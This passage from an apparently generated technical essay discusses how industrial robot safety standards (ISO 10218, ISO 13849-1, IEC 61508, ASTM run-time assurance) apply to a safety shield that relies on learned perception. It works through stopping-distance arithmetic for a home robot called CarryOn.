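Latency figures often cover only the filter. *CarryOn*'s filter takes 21 ms on average, but its perception takes 171 ms. If they run in sequence, a hand moving at 0.50 m/s travels 9.6 cm before both finish.

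### What the standards ask for

ISO 10218-1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers an industrial robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers its integration into a workplace, from design and commissioning to disposal. The integrator would usually be responsible for a shield's limits, since they depend on the workplace. ISO 10218-1 states that only the application can be validated as collaborative, so a manufacturer's certificate cannot show whether a particular shield protects the people around a particular robot.

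Part 1 also has clauses on setting the tool centre point and payload, entering safety function parameters, detecting faults, limiting motion by software, and changing components. A mandatory annex covers measuring stopping time and distance. Several of the plan's claims therefore have counterparts in the standard.

The standards grade a safety function by how reliably it has to work. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, while IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with a redundant architecture for almost all safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition instead lists default levels for each function. An emergency stop needs PL c or SIL 1. A protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain,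 and a reduced-speed limit of at most 250 mm/s each need PL d or SIL 2. A designer may choose another level if a more thorough risk assessment supports it. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* explains that applications of the same type can carry different risks. Since 7 September 2026, machines built to the new edition have been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

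PL d and SIL 2 both mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the calculation above, showing this through operation alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from component failure data, redundancy and diagnostics, which covers random hardware failures. A transform with the wrong sign is a *systematic* failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. A commentator in ELE Times welcomed the end of mandatory redundancy, partly because they considered systematic failures the greater concern in complex technology.

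The standards address systematic failures mainly by regulating how people develop and check a safety function. The final draft of ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2022), has clauses on safety software, on parameters set through software, and on validating the measures against systematic failures. Another clause covers reducing people's motivation to defeat a safety function, and a shield with many false blocks would give them that motivation. IEC 61508 covers a safety function's whole life and requires an impact analysis before each modification. The retest table is meant to serve that purpose.

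ASTM's standard for unmanned aircraft fits the structure of a shield most closely. It requires the designer to:

- develop the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that prepares their inputs to the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands;
- quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery;
- ensure that the output has exactly one source at any time;
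- detect and handle failures of the safety components themselves;
- operate only where both the monitor and the recovery function work.

For the last requirement, suppose the hand's sensors work from 0.30 m to 0.60 m and the arm brakes at 2 m/s². Stopping from 0.50 m/s takes 0.0625 m, so at that speed the system's coverage ends at about 0.54 m, ignoring delay. The standard also recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and warns against using run-time assurance to excuse a poor controller.

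### Where learned perception fits poorly

ASTM separates *assured* data, which comes with enough evidence of rigour, from *unassured* data, which an input manager has to check before the monitor uses it. The standard's example is a check that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees. A heading in radians lies between 0 and 6.28 and would pass this check, so the input manager must also compare the data with a model of the robot's motion, as the plant monitor does.

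Such comparisons work much less well for an object's label than for a hand position, which physics constrains. In *CarryOn*, a vision-language model infers from the instruction which objects the robot may touch, and a segmentation network finds them in the image. The shield then removes their points from its list of obstacles. It treats unlabeled points as obstacles, so a missing label causes a false block. But if the network labels part of an obstacle as the target, the shield no longer keeps the robot away from that part, and no range check or motion model would reveal the mistake.

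Failure data does not help either, because a network that misinterprets a certain kind of image will do so on every copy of the hardware. ISO 10218 also covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not apply to a robot that serves food at home, as *CarryOn* is meant to do.

### Safety function or additional layer?

One view is that the safety case can rest on the shield itself. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that monitors and a safe alternative keep this from affecting the system's safety, ideally with formal proof of the architecture. ASTM likewise expects its standard to provide a way to approve functions that traditional methods could not certify. ISO 10218-1 already includes software that limits motion, so a shield that keeps the arm from crossing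 a fixed plane, using only the arm's own safety-rated position, could plausibly qualify as a safety function.

The opposing view is that a shield with learned perception needs a separate certified stop beneath it. The Collins argument concerns a learned controller behind a trustworthy monitor, but in *CarryOn* the monitor also depends on learned components. Defenders of the shield alone can reply that ASTM lets the input manager combine data from several low-quality sensors to get better data. The combined data might show that an object is in the way, but it is harder to see how it would show that the robot is allowed to touch it.

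Under the current texts, the case for a separate stop is stronger for shields of this kind. ISO 10218-2 already requires emergency and protective stops for industrial robots. The learned shield can then reduce how often the robot has to rely on the stop, without being credited with the stop's reliability.

The stop adds protection only if it does not share the shield's faults. It needs its own measurement of the hand, a limit measured without the shield's camera, and a route to the drives that bypasses the shield's computer. It should also have a separately checked tool length, since a wrong length would cause errors in both layers.

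For the running example, the stop can use the stopping distance that Or gives, which adds the motion during the reaction time, the braking distance and a margin m:

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + m

With a reaction time τ of 50 ms, braking a at 2 m/s² and a margin of 10 mm, d is 97.5 mm at 0.50 m/s. If the shield fails and the policy commands full speed, the stop triggers at 0.5025 m and the hand halts at 0.59 m. If the shield works, the hand slows as it approaches, and d shrinks to 10 mm by the time the hand comes to rest 29 mm from the plane. The stop therefore never interrupts a correctly shielded approach, as long as the two layers' distance estimates are roughly equal. Cutting power to the shield's computer while the hand approaches a plane in empty space tests whether the stop works independently of the shield.
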